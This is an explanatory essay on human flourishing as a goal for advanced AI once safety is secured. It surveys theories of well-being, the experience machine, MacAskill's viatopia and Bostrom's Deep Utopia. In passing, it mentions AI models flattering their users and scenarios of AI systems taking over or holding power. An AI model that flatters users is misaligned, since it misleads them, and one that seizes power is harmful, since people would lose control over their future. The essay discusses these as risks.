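# Human flourishing as a goal for advanced AI once safety is secured

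## What flourishing means and what the question assumes

Human flourishing means a person's life going well as a whole, including health, relationships, character, activity and meaning as well as pleasant feeling. Philosophers have debated what it consists of for some 2,500 years. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have joined the debate more recently, because machines that can do much of what people do may change what is left for people to do.

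Most work on AI safety is about preventing disaster. Suppose it succeeds, so that AI systems do what people mean them to do, nobody uses them to cause a catastrophe, and no small group uses them to seize power. This is a strong assumption, but it is useful even if it is unlikely to hold, because it separates the question of what a good outcome would be from the question of how to prevent the worst ones. Those questions are usually mixed together.

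The assumption leaves open how people in such a world would spend their time, what they would be able to do, and what they would think their lives are for. An AI system that does what people intend still depends on them to decide what they want. VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, compare a tool that helps with statistical analysis to a chatbot that solves students' homework. Both are safe in the sense just assumed and may run on nearly identical algorithms, yet the chatbot is likely to impede learning.

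Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, make the same complaint about safety research in general, which they call a "floor without ceiling". Positive alignment is their name for building AI to actively support human flourishing as well as prevent harm. A model can obey every prohibition and still flatter its users, who often prefer flattery to truth. Safety researchers increasingly treat flattery as a safety failure, but a developer who has removed it still has to decide what a good conversation would be.

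VanderWeele and Teubner describe flourishing as a state in which every aspect of a person's life is good, including their communities and surroundings. People attain it only to some degree. VanderWeele and Teubner measure it with two survey questions on each of six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. They treat financial security as a means and the other five as ends. If safe AI makes everyone rich, it will directly provide financial security but may not improve the other five domains. They suspect AI could even harm those domains, because they see many of its benefits as instrumental and many of its threats as affecting things that matter in themselves, such as the friendships a teenager does not form while talking to a companion chatbot. They base this judgement on cases and call for randomised trials of particular products.

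### Four theories of well-being

Well-being is narrower than flourishing and means what is good *for* the person whose life it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the "for" with a painting by Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for those who receive it, but that leaves open whether giving it was good for the donor. A theorist of well-being has to say which things make a life go well for someone, and why. The usual scheme, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, sorts the answers into three families. Laukkonen and colleagues count perfectionism separately, which makes four.

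For hedonists, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. An evening with friends is good for someone only because it is enjoyable. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. In one thought experiment, an unborn soul can choose either eighty years of a very fulfilling human life or the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. By Bentham's measure, a long enough oyster life would be better, but many people would refuse it at any length. John Stuart Mill answered that pleasures also differ in quality, so reading Shakespeare is better than any amount of animal comfort. Critics have long replied that if nobility makes one pleasure better than another, well-being depends on something besides pleasantness.

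Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Someone who wants to write a great novel is better off for writing one, even if they don't enjoy the work. The view suits economists, who can observe people's choices far more easily than their feelings. But people want things that do them no good, and each attempt to repair the theory has met a new counterexample. Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, becoming addicted raises it. Giving priority to desires about the shape of a whole life might avoid this result, since most people do not want to be addicts. A counterexample to that version is a young man who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, but he stays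 because he has no conception of what either life would be like.

The next revision of the theory counts what a person would want with full information. In John Rawls's example, a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, so her desire passes the test. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her. Others think the theory is backwards. In their view, people want to write a good novel because they think it is worth writing, and wanting to write it doesn't make it worthwhile.

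Objective-list theorists hold that certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge, benefit a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. On this view, a man who learns the truth about his family's past is better off, even if it gives him no pleasure. The standard objection is that the theory is elitist, because it seems to imply that contented people's lives lack something they have never missed. One reply is to adopt a hybrid theory, on which friendship and knowledge benefit people only when they also want or enjoy them. Another is to separate the theory from policy, since someone can believe that knowledge is good for everyone and still oppose all paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choices for that person's own good.

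Perfectionists say that things belong on such a list because they develop and exercise characteristic human powers. On this view, learning mathematics is good for people because reasoning is part of human nature and mathematics is reasoning done well. Aristotle similarly argued that the human good lies in exercising reason in accordance with the virtues. The difficulty is that being a fine example of one's kind is not the same as having a good life. A critic can grant that a wise and courageous woman is an excellent human being but deny that her life was the best one for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats perfectionism as a kind of objective-list theory because it explains why the goods are on the list. The separate label is still useful because many people believe in a list of goods without believing that human nature explains it.

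### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) devised a case for which these theories imply different answers. Neuropsychologists can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes on your brain. You would think it was all really happening. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose your next two years of experiences from a large library. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you should plug in.

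If life in the tank is more pleasant, a hedonist has to call it better. A desire theorist can deny that it is better for anyone who wants to write a novel, not just feel as if they are writing one, because that desire goes unfulfilled. But the same theorist has to approve of the tank for the minority who would love to plug in. An objective list theorist may count the pleasure as a good, but not the friendship or the achievements, because the friend does not exist and the achievements never happened. A perfectionist can object that a person in a tank exercises hardly any human powers.

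Nozick's own reasons are closest to the perfectionist's. He argued that people want to do things and to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty. He added that the tank cuts people off from any reality deeper than a man-made one. In a later version, from 1989, he also distinguished his view from that of the desire theorists. He wrote that contact with reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is important.

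For decades, many philosophers thought the experience machine refuted hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Experience Machine* reviews experiments that make this conclusion much less secure. In one study by Dan Weijers, 84% of participants refused to plug in, but about a third of those who refused seemed to ignore the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. When Felipe De Brigard reversed the question and told people that they were already on a machine, only 13% chose reality in one version, though his samples were small. Weijers then asked what a stranger who had already spent half her life on the machine should do, and 55% chose the machine. These results suggest that people's choices partly reflect a preference for whatever they already have. De Brigard's *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) still argues this and adds aversion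 to risk as another possible cause.

Defenders of Nozick's conclusion have changed the case in response. They compare two lives that feel the same, one real and one simulated, so that nobody has to switch. Most people seem to think the real one is better, although hedonists answer that a real life also helps others and that moral approval may be influencing their judgment. Polls will not settle that dispute. The experience machine still shows what each theorist is committed to, regardless of how many people would plug in.

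Nozick also imagined other machines, including a result machine that is closer to safe AI than the tank is. It produces in the world any result that a person would have produced. If someone wants a hospital for her town, the machine produces a real hospital where real patients recover, so an objection to it can't rest on illusion or ignorance. A desire theorist has to ask whether she wanted the hospital to exist or wanted to build it. Nozick found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines, and an obedient, very capable AI system could do that without deceiving anybody.

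### Meaning in life

One thing that seems to be missing there is meaning, the worth or point a life has beyond how pleasant it is. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) argues that meaning is distinct from both happiness and morality. She starts from ordinary motives. When she visits her brother in hospital, or stays up all night sewing her daughter's butterfly costume, she acts out of love, without thinking that it is best for her or that duty requires it. People can love philosophy, the cello or a garden in much the same way, and give up ease and sleep for them.

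Wolf argues that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", which requires a person to care about something worth caring about. She tests the idea with Richard Taylor's retelling of the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever. In Taylor's version, the gods take pity and put a substance in his veins that makes him love rolling stones. Taylor thinks this makes Sisyphus's life a good one. Wolf disagrees, because the work is as futile as before and Sisyphus is now either deluded about it or too dulled to notice. She has similar doubts about a woman whose life centres on her goldfish and a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand.

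Worth without engagement does not make a life meaningful either. If the stone happens to scare off vultures that would have attacked a nearby village, and Sisyphus neither knows nor cares, his life is no more meaningful. Conscripts and assembly-line workers may know that their work is useful and still reasonably feel that something is missing. Wolf also requires the relation to be active, so admiring a good thing from a distance is not enough. In the book of the same title, Wolf (2010) says explicitly that a person must be able to do something about the valued thing or with it. That requirement would be harder to meet in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a post-instrumental condition, a world in which no practical result requires human effort.

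The weak point in Wolf's view is its reliance on objective value. Somebody has to judge that goldfish are not worth a life's devotion, and Wolf admits that her view makes no sense without some objectivity in such judgements. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt agrees with her that love is essential to a meaningful life but rejects the need for objectivity. The distinction between meaning and happiness holds whichever of them is right. Caring for a sick friend can be fulfilling and painful at once, and a life full of roller coasters and hot fudge sundaes can leave a person feeling that something is missing. How meaning relates to well-being is less clear, because an objective-list theorist could count meaning as part of well-being. Flourishing, as a life going well as a whole, includes both meaning and well-being.

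### Three accounts of what to aim at

Three accounts of a good human future draw on these ideas without matching any of the four theories exactly.

The capability-based account, which comes from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, holds that people flourish when they have real freedoms to do and be things. Functionings are the things a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person uses it, so a citizen who could easily vote but stays at home still has the capability. The account is related to the objective list, and Nussbaum's version to perfectionism, but it concerns the freedom to have the goods and leaves people to decide which to take up.

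On the value-based account, people need a world that serves what they value on reflection. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning both AI and institutions with "thick models of value". In economics, a preference is a ranking of options that leaves out the reasons for it. A thick model of value is a structured description of what someone cares about and why, and it separates lasting values from impulses and habits. Of the four theories, this account is closest to the informed version of desire theory, because it starts from the person's own concerns. But it considers the reasons for a desire as well as its strength, which brings it somewhat closer to the view that people want things because they think them good.

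The practice-based account takes the term "practice" from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A practice is a shared, complex activity with its own standards of excellence, such as chess, farming or architecture. People can get its internal goods, such as the analytical skill particular to chess, only by taking part. Chess can also bring external goods such as money and status, but people can get those in many other ways. On this account, people flourish when they have shared activities worth mastering. Like perfectionism, the account treats excellence as important, but its standards come from activities that people have built up together, not from human nature alone.

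All three answer a practical question as well as a theoretical one. A government, a school or a company that builds AI has to decide what to secure for people, or what to aim at on their behalf, and it cannot wait for philosophers to agree. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, says that nobody has settled what well-being is, but that there is agreement that close relationships, engaging work, a sense of growth and positive experiences make lives go well. That is often enough to act on. The theoretical question still matters, though, because the essay also grounds all human benefit in lived experience, and by that standard it is hard to find anything wrong with Nozick's tank.

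A theory of well-being does not determine policy. Someone who believes in objective goods may fear paternalism and so want the state to secure only the freedom to pursue them. A hedonist may have good reason to protect orchestras and chess clubs, because people who pursue pleasure directly tend not to find it.

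## Whether a safe future would be a good one by default

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), who writes for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, argues that people who are safe, rich and free probably won't work out the rest of what a good future requires. *Better Futures* treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers. The first is the chance that humanity survives this century, which means avoiding any catastrophe that leaves the future with almost no value, such as extinction or a permanent takeover by AI systems whose own existence is worth nothing. The second is how good the future will be if humanity survives, as a share of the best future it could feasibly reach.

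### Survival multiplied by quality

MacAskill compares ensuring humanity's survival with improving its future if it survives. Using numbers close to his own views, he supposes an 80% chance of survival and, given survival, a future worth 10% of the best feasible one. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the future as good as possible given survival would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the future's value given survival from 10% to just 12.5% would add as much expected value as eliminating the risk.

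If S is the chance of survival and F is the quality of the future given survival, then raising S to 100% adds (1 − S) × F in expected value, and raising F to 100% adds S × (1 − F). The second gain is larger whenever S is larger than F. If S is 95% and F is 5%, it is 361 times larger, and if S is 99% and F is 1%, it is 9,801 times larger. But if S is 10% and F is 50%, the gain from survival is nine times larger. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill accepts that the argument fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe very likely, but he thinks most people are more optimistic. The forecasting site Metaculus puts the risk of extinction this century at about 4%, and the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of any existential catastrophe at 16%.

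These ratios compare the sizes of two problems, neither of which anyone can solve completely. The gap is narrower for small improvements: with MacAskill's numbers, raising quality by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising the chance of survival by one point, though it might be far harder to do. He adds the economist Philip Trammell's point that a world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, so saving it gains less than the average figure suggests.

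The conclusion depends almost entirely on the low figure for quality and what that figure means. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between those two. If a wonderful future is worth only 10% of the best one, then a 15% chance of the best future and an 85% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed wonderful future. They acknowledge that this view is not intuitively obvious. They also distinguish hoping for such a gamble from choosing it, since it may be wrong to take huge risks on other people's behalf.

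### Why the target may be narrow

Moorhouse and MacAskill test the view by describing a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. They can choose among many cultures. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds hardly suffer. Many people would call this close to ideal, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could still fall far short because of moral mistakes its inhabitants don't notice.

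Moorhouse and MacAskill first point to history. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid rank. Often even the victims did not see that these practices were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill blame prevailing moral beliefs rather than a shortage of resources, so greater wealth alone would not have ended these practices. They think factory farming is a similar catastrophe today, and that the suffering of tens of billions of animals a year may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being. Opponents of abortion see a catastrophe in the more than 70 million abortions a year, and socialists see one in extreme inequality. These views can't all be correct, but almost any of them implies that the world has lost much of its value through an error that many people don't recognise.

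A richer civilisation could make new errors. It might own digital minds as property, or give them full voting rights and find that they soon outnumber human voters. It might also act on the wrong theory of well-being. At present hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists can agree on most policies, because money, health and education help people on all three views. They would no longer agree once a civilisation could redesign minds. It could create beings who feel constant bliss but have no friends and know nothing. A hedonist might welcome this, but an objective-list theorist would regard it as an almost total waste.

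Moorhouse and MacAskill treat value as a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, to explain how one mistake can do so much damage. If one factor is at 10% of its best, the total can't exceed 10%. Smaller shortfalls also compound, so if ten independent factors each reach 90%, the total is about 35%. Each would have to reach about 93% for the total to reach half of the possible value, and about 99% for it to reach 90%, which is Moorhouse and MacAskill's threshold for a near-best future or "eutopia".

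Their own version of the model gives each factor a random score between 0 and 1. The average score stays at one half however many factors there are, but each added factor halves the expected product. With five factors, the expected product is about 3%, three quarters of futures are worth less than 3.4%, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 48%.

This arithmetic shows how fragile value would be if its factors multiplied, but they may not. Even if they do, nobody knows how many there are, and scores of 90% on each give a total of 59% with five factors but 12% with twenty. The factors may also rise and fall together, which would make very good futures more common than the model implies. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future to a person who has everything except good mental health, and whose well-being may be closer to the average than to the best lives. That seems right,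 but an average life is still worth a good deal, so the comparison supports a milder loss of value than multiplication, which can reduce the total almost to zero.

### How much of this is about human lives

MacAskill uses "Flourishing", his second factor, to mean the value of the whole future, including animals, digital minds and beings in distant galaxies, not just how well human lives go. A future can therefore score low even if every human in it flourishes. Nobody living in a common-sense utopia would be missing anything, but it could be worth almost nothing on this scale because it occupies so little of the universe.

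So the argument only partly supports human flourishing as a goal. It includes no estimate of how good human lives would be in a safe future, and his 10% is not one. The part about well-being does apply to humans, because people with great power over their own minds and surroundings could act on a false idea of what is good for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people might engineer their own preferences, and their children's, until mediocre circumstances satisfy them completely. Their contentment would then be poor evidence that things had gone well.

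### Four objections

Even if only a small share of possible futures would be good, people might reach one by coming to agree about what is good and then pursuing it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. People already agree widely on the value of health, wealth and freedom, and over the last few centuries many societies have rejected slavery and adopted democracy. AI advisers could also clear up the factual mistakes behind many moral disputes.

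Moorhouse and MacAskill answer this in a sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They think that people agree on health and wealth mainly because both are useful for almost any goal, and that this agreement will weaken once everyone has plenty of both. They compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Past progress may not continue, because the victims of injustice often drove it by organising and protesting, which chickens can't do and digital minds designed never to complain couldn't do. People may also choose AI advisers that share their outlook, as politicians now choose like-minded human advisers.

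They also argue that the objection fails whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to come to agree. This argument is persuasive against the hope of complete agreement but weaker against partial agreement, which would be enough if more kinds of future would be good than they think.

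A second objection is that people needn't agree if they can trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. Trade could also protect beings that most people ignore. If most people would give up little by treating digital minds well, the few who care about those minds could pay them to do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider trade the most likely route to a very good future.

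Their main worry about trade is threats. Someone who knows that Bob cares about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless Bob hands over resources. Carrying out even a small share of such threats could destroy much of the future's value, on views that weigh suffering heavily. Trade also does little for two groups that want to use all the same resources for different ends, and a majority could ban what a minority values most. After considering both convergence and trade, MacAskill put the value of the future given survival at 5–10% of the best feasible one, up from below 1% in his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*. The revision shows that the objections moved him, and also that the estimate is a judgement which the arguments only loosely constrain.

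Others may reply that, on their own moral view, a future in which people are happy, free and safe has achieved most of what matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views "easygoing" and argue that few plausible views are. On one common view, twice as many resources used equally well produce twice as much value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. Critics call this view fanatical, because it implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

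Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the obvious remedy, putting an upper limit on value, usually doesn't help. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that doubling it still roughly doubles its value. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, and good and bad things count separately, the good soon reaches its limit and even a little remaining bad matters a great deal. They find only a narrow class of views easygoing, and think those views have serious problems of their own. But they consider only views that can rank all possible futures on a single scale, which they acknowledge is a substantial assumption. Someone who wants each human life to go well, and has no opinion about empty galaxies, can reasonably decline to use such a scale.

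The last objection is that even if the future will fall short, nobody can do much about it now. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection, and because of it he claims only that improving futures in which humanity survives is about as important as preventing catastrophe. He replies that work on AI safety and engineered pandemics also looked hopeless a decade ago, and became practical because people worked on it. He suggests starting with the values that developers give AI systems, the legal rights of digital minds and the rules for settling space. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* doubts that this work can attract the same support, because people agree more about what they want to avoid than about what they want. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)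 The commenter offers no data, but the abortion and inequality examples above make the claim plausible.

### Viatopia

If nobody knows what the best future looks like, it is hard to aim for it. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming first for an intermediate state he calls viatopia, in which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but can see that a good education will keep many careers open.

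MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and try to build it directly. He objects that thinkers since Plato have described perfect societies that later generations found repellent, and that ours would probably seem repellent to later generations too. The other approach sets aside ideals and solves the most urgent problems one at a time. The philosopher Karl Popper called this "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it "protopianism". MacAskill sees much to like in it, but he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at everything, to bring many huge problems at once, and a piecemeal reformer has no way to rank them. Such a reformer can't decide whether to speed AI up, so that it cures diseases sooner, or slow it down, so that people have time to become wiser and better coordinated.

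MacAskill borrows from John Rawls to describe what a viatopia would contain. Rawls listed "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests equivalents for a whole society: material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. To help people steer toward a good future, he adds that they should keep many possible futures open, have the time and the wish to reflect on their values, and debate in ways that let better arguments win over time. He describes the list as provisional.

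The newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines viatopia more exactly in its notes, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. MacAskill estimates that mere survival would give us an expected 5–10% of that future's value, so reaching the threshold would be a five- to tenfold improvement. No one could check whether a society had reached it, because that would require a ranking of futures that people don't yet have. In practice people would have to rely on the list, and a piecemeal reformer would want most of what is on it. The two approaches differ mainly over tempting choices that are hard to reverse, where someone aiming for viatopia would give up a quick gain to keep options open.

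In comments on Forethought's newsletter, one reader of the essay objected to the word "we", arguing that most people can't or won't discuss where society should go, so expecting them to reach a useful consensus is utopian too. Others doubted that there would be enough time, or enough public support for slowing down, before AI companies make irreversible changes. Another liked the idea so much that they wanted "viatopia all the way down", with society never settling on a final answer.

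*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more serious difficulty. People in a viatopia are supposed to make the risk of catastrophe very low before they make the big irreversible decisions. But lowering the risk that far would probably require irreversible decisions about world government, the settlement of space and the use of AI, the same ones they meant to postpone. Nobody has said who would decide when the period of reflection was over.

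Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* is about saturationism, a later proposal by MacAskill. On this theory, adding more lives of the same kind eventually stops making a future better, so a universe full of copies of one excellent life would not be ideal. The essay agrees that variety is good but denies that any theorist can calculate the best future. Drawing on Mill, it argues that people find out which lives are worth living by trying them, so the knowledge a theorist would need doesn't exist yet. MacAskill could accept much of this, because viatopia also starts from the premise that we don't know what the best future is. His reason for wanting viatopia is more vulnerable to this criticism, because it relies on scoring whole futures from the outside.

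### Other visions of a good future

Viatopia is one of several proposals. The survey sorts them into five groups, which overlap and which people could combine.

| Vision | How the future goes well | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance and cooperation | AI makes people so rich, and bargaining so cheap, that fighting no longer pays | People want enough more than they want to be ahead, and defence is easier than attack | People may scramble for power before the abundance arrives |
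| Liberal pluralism | Communities live by their own ideals, and anyone may leave | Someone can enforce the right to leave, even against very powerful AI | Nobody can leave the reach of the enforcer |
| Waypoints, including viatopia | People put off permanent choices and keep learning | Waiting costs less than choosing wrongly | Making the world safe may itself involve permanent choices |
| Cosmic bargain | AI successors leave humans a limited share of the universe | Humans have some leverage, or the AI systems have reasons of their own | Humans may have nothing to bargain with |
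| Preference extrapolation | AI systems work out what people would want on reflection, and act on it | The process does not distort what people want | Nobody can easily check the answer |

The cosmic bargain belongs to a world in which AI systems already hold the power, so it has little relevance if safety has succeeded. The other four still apply. The survey favours liberal pluralism because moving slowly loses time, whereas spreading the wrong values across the universe could not be undone. Liberal pluralism resembles Nozick's idea of many communities pursuing their own utopias, with none allowed to impose its own on the others. MacAskill cites this idea as one possible viatopia.

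The survey's main criticism is that most of these visions describe a stable end point and skip the dangerous period before it, when AI is advancing quickly and nobody has settled who holds power. It also criticizes the heads of AI companies, who mostly promise cures for disease, clean energy and better schools. Those things would be very good, but they would leave some old conflicts in place. For instance, only a few people can have the highest status, however rich everyone becomes.

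Nearly all of these proposals concern how people distribute power and make decisions, and they rarely address how anyone would spend a day. Most leave open whether people would still make the important decisions or would live as well-protected dependants of more intelligent systems.

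## What people would do when machines do everything better

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, starts roughly where those visions stop, with people who have built superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it creates. He asks what they would do and what their lives would be for. His answer has two stages, because losing paid work is a different problem from losing every practical reason to act, and he thinks the loss of work is much easier to deal with.

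### From unemployment to the post-instrumental condition

In the first stage, machines take over paid work, though even this may never happen completely. Bostrom considers several things that could keep people working indefinitely, including new desires, ambitious social projects and endless competition for status. If jobs do disappear and everyone has enough to live on, Bostrom thinks people would need a leisure culture that taught them to enjoy hobbies, conversation, games, nature, spirituality and the arts, and to develop their abilities through them. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, finds this part of the book especially persuasive, partly for its historical precedents.

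Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy", because someone without a job still has plenty of useful things to do. A retired woman who wants to be fit has to exercise, and if she wants to read Russian novels in the original, she has to study Russian. She can't pay anyone to do either for her. "Deep redundancy" begins when technology makes even these efforts unnecessary. Tiny robots could condition her body while she sleeps, and an AI system could edit her brain so that she wakes up knowing Russian. People in her position would have reached the post-instrumental condition.

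Bostrom applies the same test to one activity after another. Shopping loses much of its point if an AI system knows a person's tastes better than the person does. Parenting may be vulnerable too, even though most parents don't think of it as a means to anything. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes his example of an AI nanny that is emotionally responsive, enriching and even "flawed in all the right ways". If a child would be better off with the nanny, a parent who insists on doing the work is putting their own wish to be a parent ahead of the child's good.

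People could still jog, study and bring up children in this world. But Bostrom argues that many activities people value for their own sake also have a practical purpose, and that they may seem hollow without it. A man who runs every morning may love running, but he also does it for his health. If his health no longer depended on it, he would have to find out whether he loves running enough to continue.

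The parenting example is less convincing than the exercise example. A body is equally fit however it got that way, but a child's relationship with her father is with him in particular, even if another carer would look after her better. The nanny removes one of his reasons for looking after her, which is that the child needs his care to grow up well. The child still has her own reason for wanting him there, unless someone has also changed what she wants.

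In Bostrom's scenario, human nature is fully malleable, so people could avoid feeling empty by removing boredom or giving themselves a constant sense that everything matters. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the remaining worry, which is that people would feel happy and fulfilled when they had no good reason to. Susan Wolf's drugged Sisyphus is in the same position.

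### What would be left to do

Alexander reads Bostrom as answering a series of people, each with a stricter idea of what counts as cheating. Someone who objects only to pleasure produced directly in the brain could spend their time on art and science, perhaps with an enhanced ability to appreciate them. Scholars do this now, and few people think their lives are pointless. The supply of profound works might eventually run out, but Bostrom points out that small pleasures can be enjoyed again and again. A person's 162,330th cup of tea, drunk at the age of 200, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier.

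Others want challenge and the possibility of failure. For them Bostrom suggests games and sports, including mountaineering, which survive because their rules forbid the easy way to get the result. A climber can already take a helicopter to the summit, but that would defeat the purpose. AI systems could also design tasks that stretch people's enhanced abilities. Bostrom calls this "artificial purpose". Whether games could be enough to fill a whole life depends on what makes an activity worth mastering, which the practice-based account tries to explain.

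People who want to make a difference to someone else are harder to satisfy. Bostrom suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber then has a real reason to climb, and the person who pledged has helped by giving the climber a purpose. Alexander finds this gimmicky, and it is, because both people know the need was created only so that it could be met. He thinks a sporting contest that a whole community cares about is a more natural version. A footballer in a World Cup final can make millions of people happy, and their interest in the result wasn't invented to give the footballer a purpose.

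Bostrom's last group of activities consists of things one person can't do on another's behalf. A robot can't fast for someone on Yom Kippur. If a woman hoped her grandchildren would remember her, only they can fulfil that hope. These duties would remain however far technology advances, because their worth depends partly on who does them. Promises, apologies and friendships seem to work the same way, so there may be more activities of this kind than these examples suggest.

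Bostrom also asks whether people need to accomplish anything for their lives to be meaningful. In the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life is oriented toward the good in a way that produces value, which people in a post-instrumental world couldn't do. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have better opportunities to do so than people have now. This can be enough under his own theory, in which meaning comes from an encompassing purpose beyond the self. Wolf's theory is stricter because it requires active involvement, though caring for a garden that a machine could tend better may well count.

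### Whether Bostrom's answer succeeds

Bostrom argues that even if life in a deep utopia had less meaning, its pleasure and beauty might make up for the loss. Hammerton's main criticism is that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against each other. Without an account of how much each contributes to a good life, we can't know whether pleasure and beauty would be enough. Hammerton adds that Bostrom shows only that one plausible theory of meaning permits a meaningful life there. Bostrom doesn't defend that theory against its rivals, so he gives someone who accepts Metz's theory little reason to change their mind.

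Astral Codex Ten's review raises doubts about the activities that would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows exactly who has talent or which training works best. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and training how much they would lift in two years, a contest would only show who had missed the fewest sessions. If people had artificial bodies, the owner of the best one would win. Religion might suffer too, since a superintelligence might establish which religion is true, and worship without doubt could become a chore.

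These objections apply only if people allow all this knowledge and technology in their games. Sports already have rules about equipment and drugs, and a league could ban forecasts or enhanced bodies. Alexander replies that the rules would become very hard to write, because almost every advantage would be one that someone had chosen. He prefers Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where the technology doesn't work, so that a climber who falls may really die. These zones would raise hard questions, such as whether rescuers should save a climber who changes her mind on the way down. Alexander thinks that political argument over such questions could itself be a lasting source of purpose, and that Bostrom overlooks it.

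In his Overcoming Bias post *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts the premise that people like us would stay rich, peaceful and in control for long, and he expects values to change as much as technology does. He says Bostrom asks what would satisfy rich Western academics and has little to offer people who live for honour, conquest or many descendants. These objections weaken the list of surviving activities as a prediction, but they matter less to people alive now, who have to use the values they have to decide what kind of world to move towards.

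Bostrom also thinks such a remote case is worth studying because, like a particle accelerator, it uses extreme conditions to separate things that normally occur together. Work, for example, provides income, company, status, a timetable and a way of being useful all at once. Nobody has observed a post-instrumental world, but researchers have studied people who lost their jobs and people who no longer needed to work.

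### What work supplies besides income

The classic study of people who lost their work is Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel's *Marienthal* (1933). Marienthal was an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile factory closed during the Depression, leaving roughly three-quarters of families without a wage. The researchers spent the winter of 1931–32 visiting homes, collecting diaries of how people spent their time and measuring how fast they walked down the main street. Loans from the workers' library fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging. The researchers had expected people to use some of their free time to read or take part in politics. Men had trouble saying what they had done all morning, while women, who still had households to run, kept more of a routine.

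The researchers studied 100 families closely and classed 48 as resigned, 25 as apathetic, 11 as in despair and 16 as unbroken. Jahoda later argued that employment provides five things apart from pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a part in shared purposes, status, and regular activity. But the people of Marienthal were also very poor. Average monthly income per person was about 34 schillings in the unbroken families and 19 in the apathetic ones, so hunger and worry may have caused at least some of the apathy.

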